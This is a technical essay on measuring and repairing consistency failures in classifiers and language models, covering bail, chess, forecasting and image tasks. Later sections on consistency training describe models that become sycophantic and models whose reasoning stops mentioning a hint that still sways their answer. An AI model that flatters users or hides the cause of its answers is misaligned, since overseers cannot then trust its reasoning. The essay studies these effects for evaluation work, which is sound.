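A classifier that is 97% accurate on both the original and the changed inputs can contradict itself on at most 6% of pairs. If it contradicts itself on 10% of pairs, the sum of the two error rates, $e_1 + e_2$, is at least 10%, so the average error rate on these inputs is at least 5%. Computing this lower bound requires no labels. For a rule that links three answers, such as transitivity, three error rates add up, so 97% accuracy allows violations in up to 9% of cases.

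The violation rate can be far below the bound. Suppose there are only two labels and the rule requires the same answer twice. A pair then conflicts when exactly one of its answers is wrong, so

$$v = e_1 + e_2 - 2b,$$

where $b$ is the share of pairs with both answers wrong. At 97% accuracy, $v$ is 5.8% if the errors on the two inputs are unrelated, and 0 if the classifier always repeats its mistakes. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 24% of the JudgeBench pairs and changed 24.6% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. If it was equally accurate in both orders, it chose the wrong answer both times for about 12% of the pairs. Swapping the answers therefore exposes only about half of its errors.

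Test accuracy usually covers only the original inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 97% of its test set right, but 10% of pairs conflict. Then $e_2$, its error rate on the changed inputs, is at least 7%, more than twice its 3% error rate on the original ones.

The error rates in the bound must be measured on the same pairs as the violation rate. If a search finds a violating variant for 90% of the test cases, the classifier can still be 97% accurate on the originals. It must then be wrong on at least 87% of the variants that the search selected.

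### One input in a million

Suppose one ordinary input in a million is of some rare kind, such as a defendant with a very unusual combination of charges. Whether the classifier gets all of these inputs right or all of them wrong changes its accuracy by at most a millionth. About 99 out of 100 test sets of 10,000 examples would contain none of them. To have a 95% chance of including one, a developer would need about three million labelled examples.

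Someone who knows about the region can submit an input from it every time. If one user in a thousand does this, the share of inputs from the region rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, although the classifier and its test accuracy have not changed.

*Can AI Detect Life?* describes a classifier with a similar gap. Its inputs are programs of nine instructions, each chosen from 26, so there are 5.43 trillion possible programs. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them can copy themselves. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise these and tested it on 7,236 programs, half of them self-copying and half drawn at random from the rest. It made two errors, for a test accuracy of 99.97%.

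In both errors, the network accepted a program that cannot copy itself. It was tested on 3,618 such programs, so its error rate on them was 0.055%, with a 95% interval of about 0.015% to 0.2%. Those programs were drawn at random, so the same rate should hold for all 5.43 trillion. The network would therefore wrongly accept around 3 billion programs, or about 80,000 for every program that can copy itself.

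The researchers then searched for programs that the network would accept. Each search started from a random program, or from one that repeats a single instruction, and changed one instruction at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the network's confidence. From random starts, the average confidence rose from 0% to 83% after 50 queries and 99.7% after 100. By 150 queries, it was 100% to two decimal places. None of the 1,560 searches ended on a program that can copy itself. By contrast, there is only about a 15% chance that 300 random programs would include at least one that the network wrongly accepts.

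Other neural networks, random forests and logistic regression were also easy to fool, though random forests were slightly harder. These errors are wrong answers on inputs whose correct label is known, not violations of a consistency rule, but they clearly show that a classifier can have high test accuracy and still make errors that a search finds almost every time.

### When accuracy is enough

There is a good case that test accuracy is all a user needs if new inputs resemble the test set and nobody selects them. Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort incoming emails by department. Next month's emails will look much like last month's, customers gain nothing by fooling the classifier, and a mistake only means that someone has to forward an email. The expected harm per email is then the error rate times the harm from one mistake, so a failure that affects one email in a million adds at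 most a millionth of the harm from one mistake. Contradictions add no further harm, because the accuracy figure already counts the errors in them. The company should therefore choose a classifier that is 98% accurate and contradicts itself on some reworded emails over one that is 97% accurate and never does.

This argument depends on the mix of inputs as well as their kind. Half of the programs in the artificial-life test could copy themselves, and so could 99.94% of those the network accepted. If somebody used the network on programs drawn at random, nearly all the programs it accepted would be unable to copy themselves, even though the test covered every kind of program involved.

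Test accuracy is a good measure of a classifier only when its errors are about equally serious. Suppose that 0.5% of defendants have very long records and that a bail classifier gets 40% of them wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but the defendants in this group would have good reason to object.

### When something can lead to the failure

Inputs found by search matter if the classifier's actual use can lead to them. This can happen when people control their inputs and gain from a particular decision. Spam senders, for example, can reword their messages. The human-rights classifier got 81.6% of its test cases right, but rewording one well-chosen fact overturned half of its "no breach" decisions. A lawyer who drafts such a text could try several wordings.

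Optimisation can also cause classifier failures unintentionally. If a researcher looked for new self-copying programs by searching for those that the artificial-life network classifies with the highest confidence, they would be repeating the search that found the network's errors, and would mostly collect false positives. The same problem arises whenever a program generates many candidates and keeps the ones that a classifier scores highest.

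High volume can also expose rare failures. A service that makes ten million decisions a day will receive about ten inputs a day from a one-in-a-million region. Whether this matters depends on the harm each failure does, which is trivial for a misfiled email but serious for a missed tumour.

However, a tester's search only shows what is possible. The pawnless chess positions on which Leela contradicts itself hardly ever occur between strong players. A defendant cannot rewrite his criminal record to get a better bail decision. For each kind of failure, a tester should ask who could produce such an input, what they would gain and how many attempts they would get. If a bank allows five applications per person, a search that takes 300 queries may be impractical for one applicant, but it would still be practical for a company that submits applications for thousands of people.

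### Whether one violation should rule a model out

Fluri and colleagues describe the contradictions they found as "a major barrier to placing trust in current models" for critical decisions. They add that even a future model that passes simple consistency checks should not be trusted absolutely.

The best argument for checking consistency is that in many high-stakes tasks nobody can measure accuracy. If no one can say which bail decisions are right, a contradiction may be the only firm evidence about the model, and it shows a mistake. Simple rules also catch only some mistakes, so each violation suggests that there are others. A rare mistake in a strong system can be serious. In one position from a master-level chess game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force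 checkmate.

It is also unfair to keep a man in jail when he would have been released if he had one more conviction on his record, even if this happens to nobody else.

Leela plays far better than any human despite contradicting itself, so banning every system that does so would replace it with players who blunder more often. The same problem arises in court, because human judges contradict themselves too.

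In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) tested 81 magistrates from 44 courts in England and Wales. Each read 41 short descriptions of defendants and chose between release, release with conditions, and custody. Seven of the descriptions repeated earlier ones with only the defendant's name changed, and the new name never suggested a different race or sex. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, a third of the magistrates were consistent on the repeated cases, and experience made no difference. Dhami found that the magistrates were highly confident in their decisions.

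These figures are shares of magistrates, not of decisions. If two thirds of magistrates changed at least one of seven decisions, then at least 9.5% of the repeated decisions changed. If every decision was equally likely to change, independently of the others, the rate was about 14.5%. GPT-3.5-turbo contradicted itself on 5% of defendants, even though it was tested on ten altered records for each.

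The comparison is rough because the magistrates saw the same case twice, while the model saw records altered to look better or worse. A magistrate who switched between release with and without conditions may also have counted as inconsistent, a choice the model did not have. The magistrates worked on paper, and only 30% of those who received the booklet completed it in time. A fair comparison would give both the same altered records and the same options.

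Experts in other fields also change their minds. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 examiners each compare 25 pairs of fingerprints for a second time, about seven months after the first, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive". The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, so examiners may be more consistent in everyday work. In the original test, the examiners wrongly matched prints from different fingers in only 0.1% of the relevant comparisons. So people can change about one decision in ten and still rarely make the most serious kind of mistake.

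A defender of the strict view could reply that a model's contradictions are worse than a magistrate's. One model may decide every case in a country, so the same flaw affects everyone with the same kind of record. People can also search a model for flaws by querying it thousands of times, which they cannot do to a magistrate. And a defendant who appeals to a second magistrate gets a fresh judgement, while a second run of the same model will probably repeat the first decision. These are good reasons to test models more thoroughly than people and to let defendants appeal to someone other than the model, but not to prefer a magistrate who makes more mistakes.

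The strict view is most convincing when the rule is easy to enforce. For example, a developer can wrap a risk model so that an extra felony never lowers the predicted risk. If such a simple fix exists and would not make other decisions worse, there is little excuse for using a model that breaks the rule.

### Whether more consistent models are more accurate

If consistent models were also reliably more accurate, testers could use consistency to compare models when they have no labels. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether this holds for forecasts of real events. They built forecasters from eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them about events that occurred after the models' training data ended. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles.

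They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They measured consistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a simulated market. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the guaranteed profit is about one cent. If it answers 89% and 1%, the profit is nearly six cents. Both pairs miss a total of 100% by 10 points, so the measure that Fluri and colleagues use for negation treats them as equally inconsistent. The second pair gives a larger profit because an 89% chance of happening implies an 11% chance of not happening, and 11% and 1% are very different forecasts to bet on.

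The table shows the correlation between the size of forecasters' contradictions and their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, in which more contradictory forecasters always made worse forecasts.

| Rule | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| $\Pr(A)\Pr(B \mid A) = \Pr(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is consistent with A and with B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
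| Rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is consistent with A and with B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For the rule about conditional probabilities, contradictions were a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. For negation, they were a fairly good guide on one set and misleading on the other. These correlations are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. With 14, for example, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.86.

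Paleka and colleagues suggest that part of the correlation arises because more capable models do better at both tasks. They compared the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Contradictions over all ten rules predicted forecasting skill slightly better than MMLU error rates did.

They also checked whether making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate. Their program asks a model several related questions and moves its forecasts to the nearest consistent values, as judged by the betting measure. For example, it would change the 50% and 60% above to about 45% and 55%. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced violations of the rules used in the adjustment, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve the Brier score. A model that always answers 50% obeys the negation and rewording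 rules perfectly, so training a model on such rules could make it more consistent but no more useful.

Evidence from chess is weaker. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another program that plays better than any human, and found that it violated every rule they tried. They conclude that a stronger program is not necessarily more consistent. But they note that the two programs' scores are not directly comparable, so their results don't establish which program is more consistent.

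### Whether consistent answers are more often right

Another use of consistency is to decide which of a classifier's answers to trust. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined this in 201 evaluations of image classifiers. They made six small changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. An answer got a high consistency score if the label stayed the same and the classifier's confidence barely changed. They compared this score with the classifier's confidence on the unchanged image.

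The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer scored higher than every wrong one.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
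| Networks fully trained on small photos | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen networks of various designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Networks with five retrained last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

Consistency did worse than confidence in every group, and in the first group it took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Combining the two did not help either. When Kalita and Singh added label stability to a formula that already used confidence, the result changed by 0.001.

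They explain this with a short proof. A network gives every label a raw score and chooses the highest. Write $\gamma$ for the lead of the winning label over the runner-up, and $\Delta$ for the list of changes in the raw scores when the image changes. The label can change only if a rival makes up the lead, so

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\text{winner}}| + |\Delta_{\text{rival}}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert,$$

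where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of $\Delta$. Suppose the winner has a score of 5 and the runner-up has 2. If the change lowers the winner to 4 and raises the runner-up to 3.5, the two have moved by 2.5 in total, which is less than the lead of 3, so the label stays the same.

Checking consistency therefore adds information only if the scores change more for wrong answers than for right answers with the same lead. Kalita and Singh measured this and found almost no difference. The labels that change are mostly those with a small lead, and we can compute the lead from the unchanged image alone.

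The exceptions were images on which confidence is misleading. On very noisy photos, the classifiers were far too confident, and consistency separated right from wrong answers better than the lead did, by 0.05 to 0.11. But combining consistency with confidence helped much only if the researchers fitted the combination on labelled images with similar noise. An attack that changed pixels slightly to make the classifier wrong also made it confident in the wrong label, so confidence was worse than guessing at telling attacked from clean images (0.37), while consistency scored 0.83.

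An attacker who knows about the consistency check can get around it by choosing changes that also keep the label stable. In an experiment with four networks and somewhat larger pixel changes, the check scored 0.09 against these attacks. But only 6% of them changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

Kalita and Singh also found models that were often wrong but mostly consistent. Four networks trained to recognise eye diseases in retinal scans got only 62% to 65% of the test images right, but kept the same label under 91% to 93% of the small changes. Networks of the same designs were about as stable on ordinary small photos, where they got 84% to 88% right. For an error rate of 37%, the bound allows conflicts on up to 74% of pairs, far more than these networks produced.

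Part of the gap between consistency and accuracy came from the mix of images. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen (deposits under the retina), compared with 25% of the test scans. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable as its other answers. Correcting for the different mix closed about 40% of the gap.

### Models with the same accuracy

Many different models can do equally well on one test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine how the model behaves on other inputs. For example, two loan models might agree on every applicant in the test set but make opposite decisions about applicants with long contracts and moderate incomes, if the test set contains no such applicants.

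The paper recommends stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary test sets miss. Some compare accuracy between groups, such as older and younger patients. Others measure accuracy on data from a different source, such as another hospital. Contrastive tests measure how the output changes when an individual input changes, because averages can hide such effects. A test of a consistency rule is a contrastive test that needs no labels.

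In earlier experiments on RewardBench, GPT-5.4 was as accurate as GPT-6 Astra but contradicted itself over three times as often. At that accuracy, either model could have contradicted itself on up to 15% of pairs. The two classifiers for criminal records were also about equally accurate, but only one broke the misdemeanor rule.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) treats violations of monotonicity in a model for prostate cancer as a sign of underspecification. The researchers plotted the average predicted risk against one feature at a time and looked for curves that moved opposite to the expected direction. Such a plot is quick to make, but it can miss violations, because the average may still rise with a feature when the predicted risk wrongly falls for some patients.

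When two models are equally accurate on the test set, a tester who cares about a rule should choose the one that breaks it less often.

### What disagreement between classifiers proves

The bound also applies to two classifiers tested on the same inputs, because they cannot both be right where they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the inputs, their average error rate is at least 10%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this idea into a method for evaluating classifiers without labels.

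The paper's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a collection of questions for comparing chatbots. GPT-4 and the creators of MT-Bench each labelled every pair as "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". They disagreed on 11 pairs, so their average error rate must be at least 22%. With a vote among other human experts as the answer key, the creators made 11 errors and GPT-4 made 13, an average error rate of 48%. This is so far above the 22% minimum mainly because both gave the same wrong answer on 5 of the 14 pairs where they agreed.

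Corrada-Emmanuel's method can also work from totals alone. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times, while the creators' totals were 5, 10 and 10. The method checks every possible answer key to see whether both graders could have got more than, say, 80% of each label right. If no key allows this, at least one grader must have got 80% or less of some label right, and the method raises an alarm.

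Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals trigger the alarm at any threshold above 46%, but this seems too low. If the answer key had 6 pairs where the first answer was better, 15 where the second was better and 4 ties, both graders could have got at least two thirds of each label right. They could not both have done better than two thirds on every label, because the key could then have at most 5 pairs where the first answer was better (GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times), 14 where the second was better and 4 ties. That makes only 23 of the 25 pairs. The totals therefore justify an alarm only for thresholds of about 67% or more.

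The same reasoning applies to the people who label test sets. Human experts agreed with each other on about 80% of the judgements in MT-Bench. If each pair has one right label, two experts who disagree on 20% of the pairs have an average error rate of at least 10%. A classifier that matches one such expert's labels 97% of the time may mostly have learned to copy that expert, including the mistakes.

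### Wording the claim

Each kind of evidence supports a claim about particular inputs, rules or searches. The table gives examples of justified wording, with 95% intervals where they apply.

| Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|
| 9,700 of 10,000 random cases match their labels | "On cases from this source, the classifier agrees with these labels 96.6% to 97.3% of the time." |
| 100 of 1,000 random pairs break a hard rule | "Between 8.3% and 12.0% of pairs made this way break the rule, so the average error rate on them is at least 4%." |
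| No violations in 3,000 independent pairs that could break the rule | "Fewer than 0.1% of such pairs break the rule." |
| A search with 300 queries per case succeeds on 600 of 1,000 cases | "Someone with the same access and 300 queries can find a contradiction for about 60% of cases." |
| The same search finds nothing, but does find planted faults | "This search found no violations, and it can detect faults at least as common as the planted ones." |
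| A verifier proves the rule for a region | "No input in this region breaks the rule, if the verifier is correct and rounding does not matter." |
| Two classifiers disagree on 20% of a set of items | "Their average error rate on these items is at least 10%." |
| Two classifiers agree on every item | "Either both are right or both make the same mistakes." |

To claim that a classifier is good enough for a particular use, the tester also has to state who can choose its inputs, how many attempts they get, and who or what would otherwise make the decisions.

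## Repairing the classifier and testing it again

A confirmed violation proves that at least one of a classifier's decisions is wrong, but not which. Repairing the classifier requires either finding out which decisions are wrong or making the decisions agree without knowing.

### Training on the violations

The most direct repair is to add the violations to the training data. This is easiest when the task supplies the right answer, as in the spacecraft game that Christakis and colleagues tested alongside their classifiers. The landing program, which is not a classifier, learns by trial and error from a score, so a developer can make it practise from a difficult starting position without knowing the best moves. The two rules tested were that lowering the ground, which gives the program more time, must not reduce the number of successful landings, and that raising the ground must not increase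 it.

Christakis and colleagues trained ten programs normally, starting every practice game from a random position. They trained ten more with a guided method:

1. After every five rounds of practice, test the program against the rules and add the starting positions of any violations to a pool.
2. Start some of the later games from positions in the pool. Favour recent finds, but include old ones so that the program stays able to handle them.
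3. Increase the share of these games as training goes on.

The comparison used the version with the fewest violations from each training run. Guided training gave fewer violations in eight of the ten runs and the same number in two, and the average fell from 16.7 to 10.9. If the guidance had no effect, all eight differences would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The average score rose from 177 to 193, but only because of one run in which the normal program scored 15 and the guided one 220. Over the other nine runs, the guided programs scored slightly lower, averaging about 190 against 195 for the normal ones.

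Choosing the version with the fewest violations makes both counts look better than they are, because a version can do well in one test by luck. When Christakis and colleagues instead took the highest-scoring version from each run, guided training gave fewer violations in seven runs and more in three.

Somebody usually has to supply the labels for a classifier. For example, the model refused the man bail when his record showed one conviction but not when it showed two. If a judge would refuse him bail with one conviction, the rule means he should also be refused with two. If the judge would grant it, the record with two convictions needs its own label. If violations found by search describe very unusual defendants but make up a tenth of the training data, the classifier may also become less accurate on ordinary defendants.

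### Adding a penalty for breaking a rule

Li and colleagues, who measured BERT's contradictions about pairs of sentences, avoided labelling by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Write $c(A,B)$ for the probability the model gives to "contradiction" when $A$ comes first. The penalty for breaking the symmetry rule is

$$|\log c(A,B) - \log c(B,A)|.$$

The penalty is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 1.39 when they are 0.8 and 0.2. A similar penalty applies to violations of transitivity. The developer multiplies each penalty by a weight and adds the result to the usual loss on labelled examples.

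Li and colleagues trained BERT models on labelled pairs, then trained them further with the penalties. As a control, they trained other copies further in the same way but without the penalties. The table shows accuracy on two labelled test sets and violation rates on 100,000 new groups of image captions. As before, $\rho$ is the global violation rate and $\tau$ is the conditional one.

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry $\rho$ | Symmetry $\tau$ | Transitivity $\rho$ | Transitivity $\tau$ |
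|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All labels* | | | | | | |
| No penalty | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| Symmetry, labelled pairs | 90.3% | 84.1% | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Symmetry, unlabelled pairs added | 90.5% | 84.3% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Symmetry and transitivity | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| *1% of labels* | | | | | | |
| No penalty | 80.3% | 71.0% | 32.4% | 75.0% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
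| Symmetry and transitivity | 80.6% | 71.1% | 7.8% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The penalties cut violations sharply and barely changed accuracy, but much of the improvement came from the model answering "neutral" more often. In one training run, symmetry violations fell by a factor of about 12, from 16,091 to 1,302. A factor of about 5 came from the model using the label "contradiction" less, as the number of pairs that got it in at least one order fell from 26,803 to 5,327. The remaining factor of about 2.5 came from better agreement between the two orders when the model did use the label.

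The individual transitivity rules show the same thing for that run:

| Labels for $(A,B)$ and $(B,C)$ | Broken before | Broken after |
|---|---|---|
| entailment, entailment | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| entailment, contradiction | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| neutral, entailment | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| neutral, contradiction | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The repaired model hardly improved on the two rules that require a particular label. When it predicts that $A$ entails $B$ and $B$ contradicts $C$, it still gets the third pair wrong almost half the time, though it predicts this combination much less often than before.

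The extra "neutral" answers may well be right, because the caption pairs are random sentences on the same topic. But nobody labelled the pairs, and Li and colleagues doubt that the roughly 7,000 neutral examples in the test sets are enough to show whether those answers are right. They also note that without any labelled examples, the penalties could push every answer to "neutral", which breaks none of these rules. Larger penalty weights significantly reduced accuracy on labelled validation data, so Li and colleagues chose the weights by accuracy.

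A penalty also enforces a rule in cases that should be exceptions. To address this, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) collects about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details and labels each pair by whether those details affect what a correct response requires. Training then equalises the model's average reward across the pairs that should get equivalent responses. The paper reports more consistent answers with no loss of quality.

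### Using the model's own answers as targets

Language models often change their answers because of a hint in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to ignore the hint by using its own answers without the hint as labels. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that two versions of this method made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such hints. It adds that taking the labels from the current model avoids training on outdated answers.

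The method treats the answer without the hint as the right one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with hints. The hint named the correct option in 239 of them, and Gemma answered 144 of those incorrectly without the hint, so its training target for those 144 was a wrong answer. After training, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The rule that a hint shouldn't change the answer still holds, because a hint never changes which option is correct, but a model can also follow the rule by being wrong both times.

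Copying can also reinforce a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to respond to prompts that encourage bad behaviour as they would without the encouragement. According to Gupta and colleagues, models that already tended to agree with users became more likely to do so.

Consistency training can also make a model's remaining contradictions harder to explain. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a hint still changed a model's answer after training. In these cases, models trained to reproduce the whole response they gave to the prompt without the hint mentioned the hint much less often. Someone reading the model's reasoning to find out why it contradicted itself would therefore be more likely to miss the cause.

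Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final answers. If a model picks option B in 5% of its replies without the hint and 40% with it, training pushes the 40% towards 5% and does not constrain the wording of the replies. This largely preserved the model's mentions of the hint. Rate matching used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for copying, but needed 128 sampled replies to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all.

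### Repairs that leave the model alone

Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers removes only the contradictions caused by chance. Chance explained about a fifth of GPT-3.5-turbo's strong rewording violations in the forecasting control, so averaging repeats would leave most of them.

Averaging over variants works better if the variants form a closed set. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The average is 55% whichever order the user presents the answers in. If the judge is deterministic, one extra query makes it consistent when the order is swapped, though the average may still favour the wrong answer. A chess position without pawns has eight rotated and mirrored versions, including the original, so the same repair takes eight scores instead of one.

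A rewording can itself be reworded, so averaging a model's forecasts for a question and its rewording may still leave contradictions. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model forecasts 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording of it, and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. Averaging each forecast with the next gives 55% and 65%, which still disagree. In their experiments, applying the adjustment repeatedly reduced violations further. For a rule about pairs, each round doubles the number of queries, so four rounds take 16 queries per forecast.

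A developer can constrain a model so that it cannot break a monotonicity rule, for example by requiring nonnegative weights. This works only if the rule has no exceptions and the developer thought of it in advance.

The remaining option is to send contradictory cases to a person, which requires running variants of every real case. With ten altered records per defendant, as in the bail experiment, the system would make eleven queries per defendant and refer 5% of defendants to a judge. The share depends heavily on the model. On JudgeBench, the system would refer about 1% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra and about a quarter with GPT-OSS 120B. Referral catches only errors that show up as contradictions, so it would miss a defendant whom the model wrongly refuses bail on all eleven records.

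### Whether fixing one rule fixes others

Fluri and colleagues tested this in 2023 by changing the instructions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one prompt, they told the model to write down the opposite of the question and answer both together, which should help with negation. In another, they told it to restate the question in a standard form and answer that, which should help with rewording. The table shows the share of strong violations.

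| Model and prompt | Negation | Rewording | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, rewording prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, rewording prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

The negation prompt helped both models with negation, but GPT-4 got worse on the other two rules. Its rewording violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, and its Bayes violations from 30 to 35 of 51. In tests this small, chance could explain both increases. Fluri and colleagues call the result a small bit of evidence that improving one check need not improve others. The rewording prompt did not clearly help even with rewording.

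These models are now old, and prompting was only a substitute for training. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained models on one kind of hint and tested them on others. Gupta and colleagues trained on suggested answers and tested on five other kinds, such as a planted earlier answer or worked examples with wrong labels. All four training methods they compared reduced the influence of suggested answers, but had a weaker effect on the other kinds. Training Llama to copy whole answers barely changed the influence of the other kinds.

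Imran and colleagues trained the models on arguments for a wrong option and tested them on five other kinds of hint. For Llama, the gains from copying carried over to the other hints. For GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, copying brought no gain on average, mainly because the model became more likely to follow a hint spread over several turns of conversation. The gains from rate matching carried over for both models.

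The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on copying for the same Llama model. They trained on different hints, and Imran and colleagues had the model reason step by step while Gupta and colleagues asked for a letter straight away. A transfer result from one setup may not hold in another. Even moving the trained hint can undo most of a repair. When the hint came first in the prompt, as in training, every method in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues removed at least 80% of the errors that wrong hints caused. When it came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%.

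These hints all concern one family of rules, invariance to irrelevant text, and there is less evidence on transfer between different kinds of rule. Li and colleagues penalised only symmetry violations, and the conditional rate of transitivity violations also fell from 15.2% to 6.3%, though the shift towards "neutral" probably explains part of this. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts, the improvements did not reliably carry over to other rules, but adjusting for negation and rewording together improved consistency with both.

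An average over rules can hide a new fault. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* compared GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning, which a developer might switch on as a repair. The paper counts a group of five related questions as passed only if the model answers all five correctly.

| Type of question | Groups passed, no reasoning | Groups passed, with reasoning |
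|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |
| Three other types | 94% to 100% | 94% to 100% |
| **All types** | **86.6%** | **86.6%** |

With reasoning, the model answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and was wrong every time. Its accuracy on the original questions, before reformulation, fell from 98.9% to 92.9%. The overall pass rate did not change.

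### Why old counterexamples stop counting

If a developer repairs a classifier by training on the violations already found, counting how many of them are gone doesn't show whether the repair works on other cases, because the classifier may have learned only those it was trained on. Suppose 10,000 possible pairs break a rule and the developer trains on 100 of them. A model that memorised the 100 would pass every old test and still fail on the other 9,900.

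Passing the old counterexamples is poor evidence that a repair worked, even if the developer never trained on them, because the tester picked them for being failures of the old model. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier with a different random seed and no repair, and the old and new versions each break a rule on 1% of pairs, but on unrelated pairs. The new one would pass about 99% of the old counterexamples without being any better. In practice the failures of two similar models overlap, so the figure would be lower, but some of the apparent improvement would still come from how the tester picked the pairs.

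Old counterexamples are still worth keeping. If the repaired model breaks a hard rule on one of them, that proves an error.

### The retest

The tester should set aside some starting cases and some rules before the repair begins, and the developer should use neither in training nor in choosing between repaired versions. The retest then has six steps:

1. **Write down what would count as success.** Fix the rules, thresholds, sample sizes and search budgets in advance. Gupta and colleagues recorded their predictions before each experiment and reported the failures, including a prediction that every method would at least halve the influence of the trained hint on Gemma.
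2. **Test the version that people will use.** Gupta and colleagues found that merging the parameters added by training into the main model, at reduced numerical precision, changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a tolerance they had set. Reading the model's choice from its first output token instead of its full reply gave a different answer on up to a fifth of prompts.
3. **Measure accuracy again**, on the same labelled examples for the old and new models. Count the changes in each direction. If 30 of 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy fell by one percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4.
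4. **Measure the ordinary violation rate on new cases**, with the global and conditional rates side by side and the share of each label. Gupta and colleagues found that one repaired Gemma model answered D to 54% of questions without any hint. Such a model seems to resist every hint that names another letter.
5. **Search again from new starting cases**, using the old search with its old budget and at least one search of a different kind. A repair may block one search method without removing the violations, so the tester should also plant faults in a copy of the repaired model and check that the search finds them.
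6. **Test rules that played no part in the repair**, including cases where the decision ought to change. A model that has learned to ignore a feature passes any rule that only forbids changes. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another program generate the checks that it expects the model to fail.

A control, such as the copies that Li and colleagues trained further without penalties, helps with all of these. Without one, a developer could mistake gains from the extra training for gains from the repair.

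Suppose a developer repairs a risk model that broke the felony rule, and the retest gives these invented results, all on people whose records the developer did not use in the repair:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 5,000 people | 74.0% | 73.8% |
| Felony rule, one random change each, 3,000 people | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Felony rule, old search, 300 queries each, 500 people | 40% | 12% |
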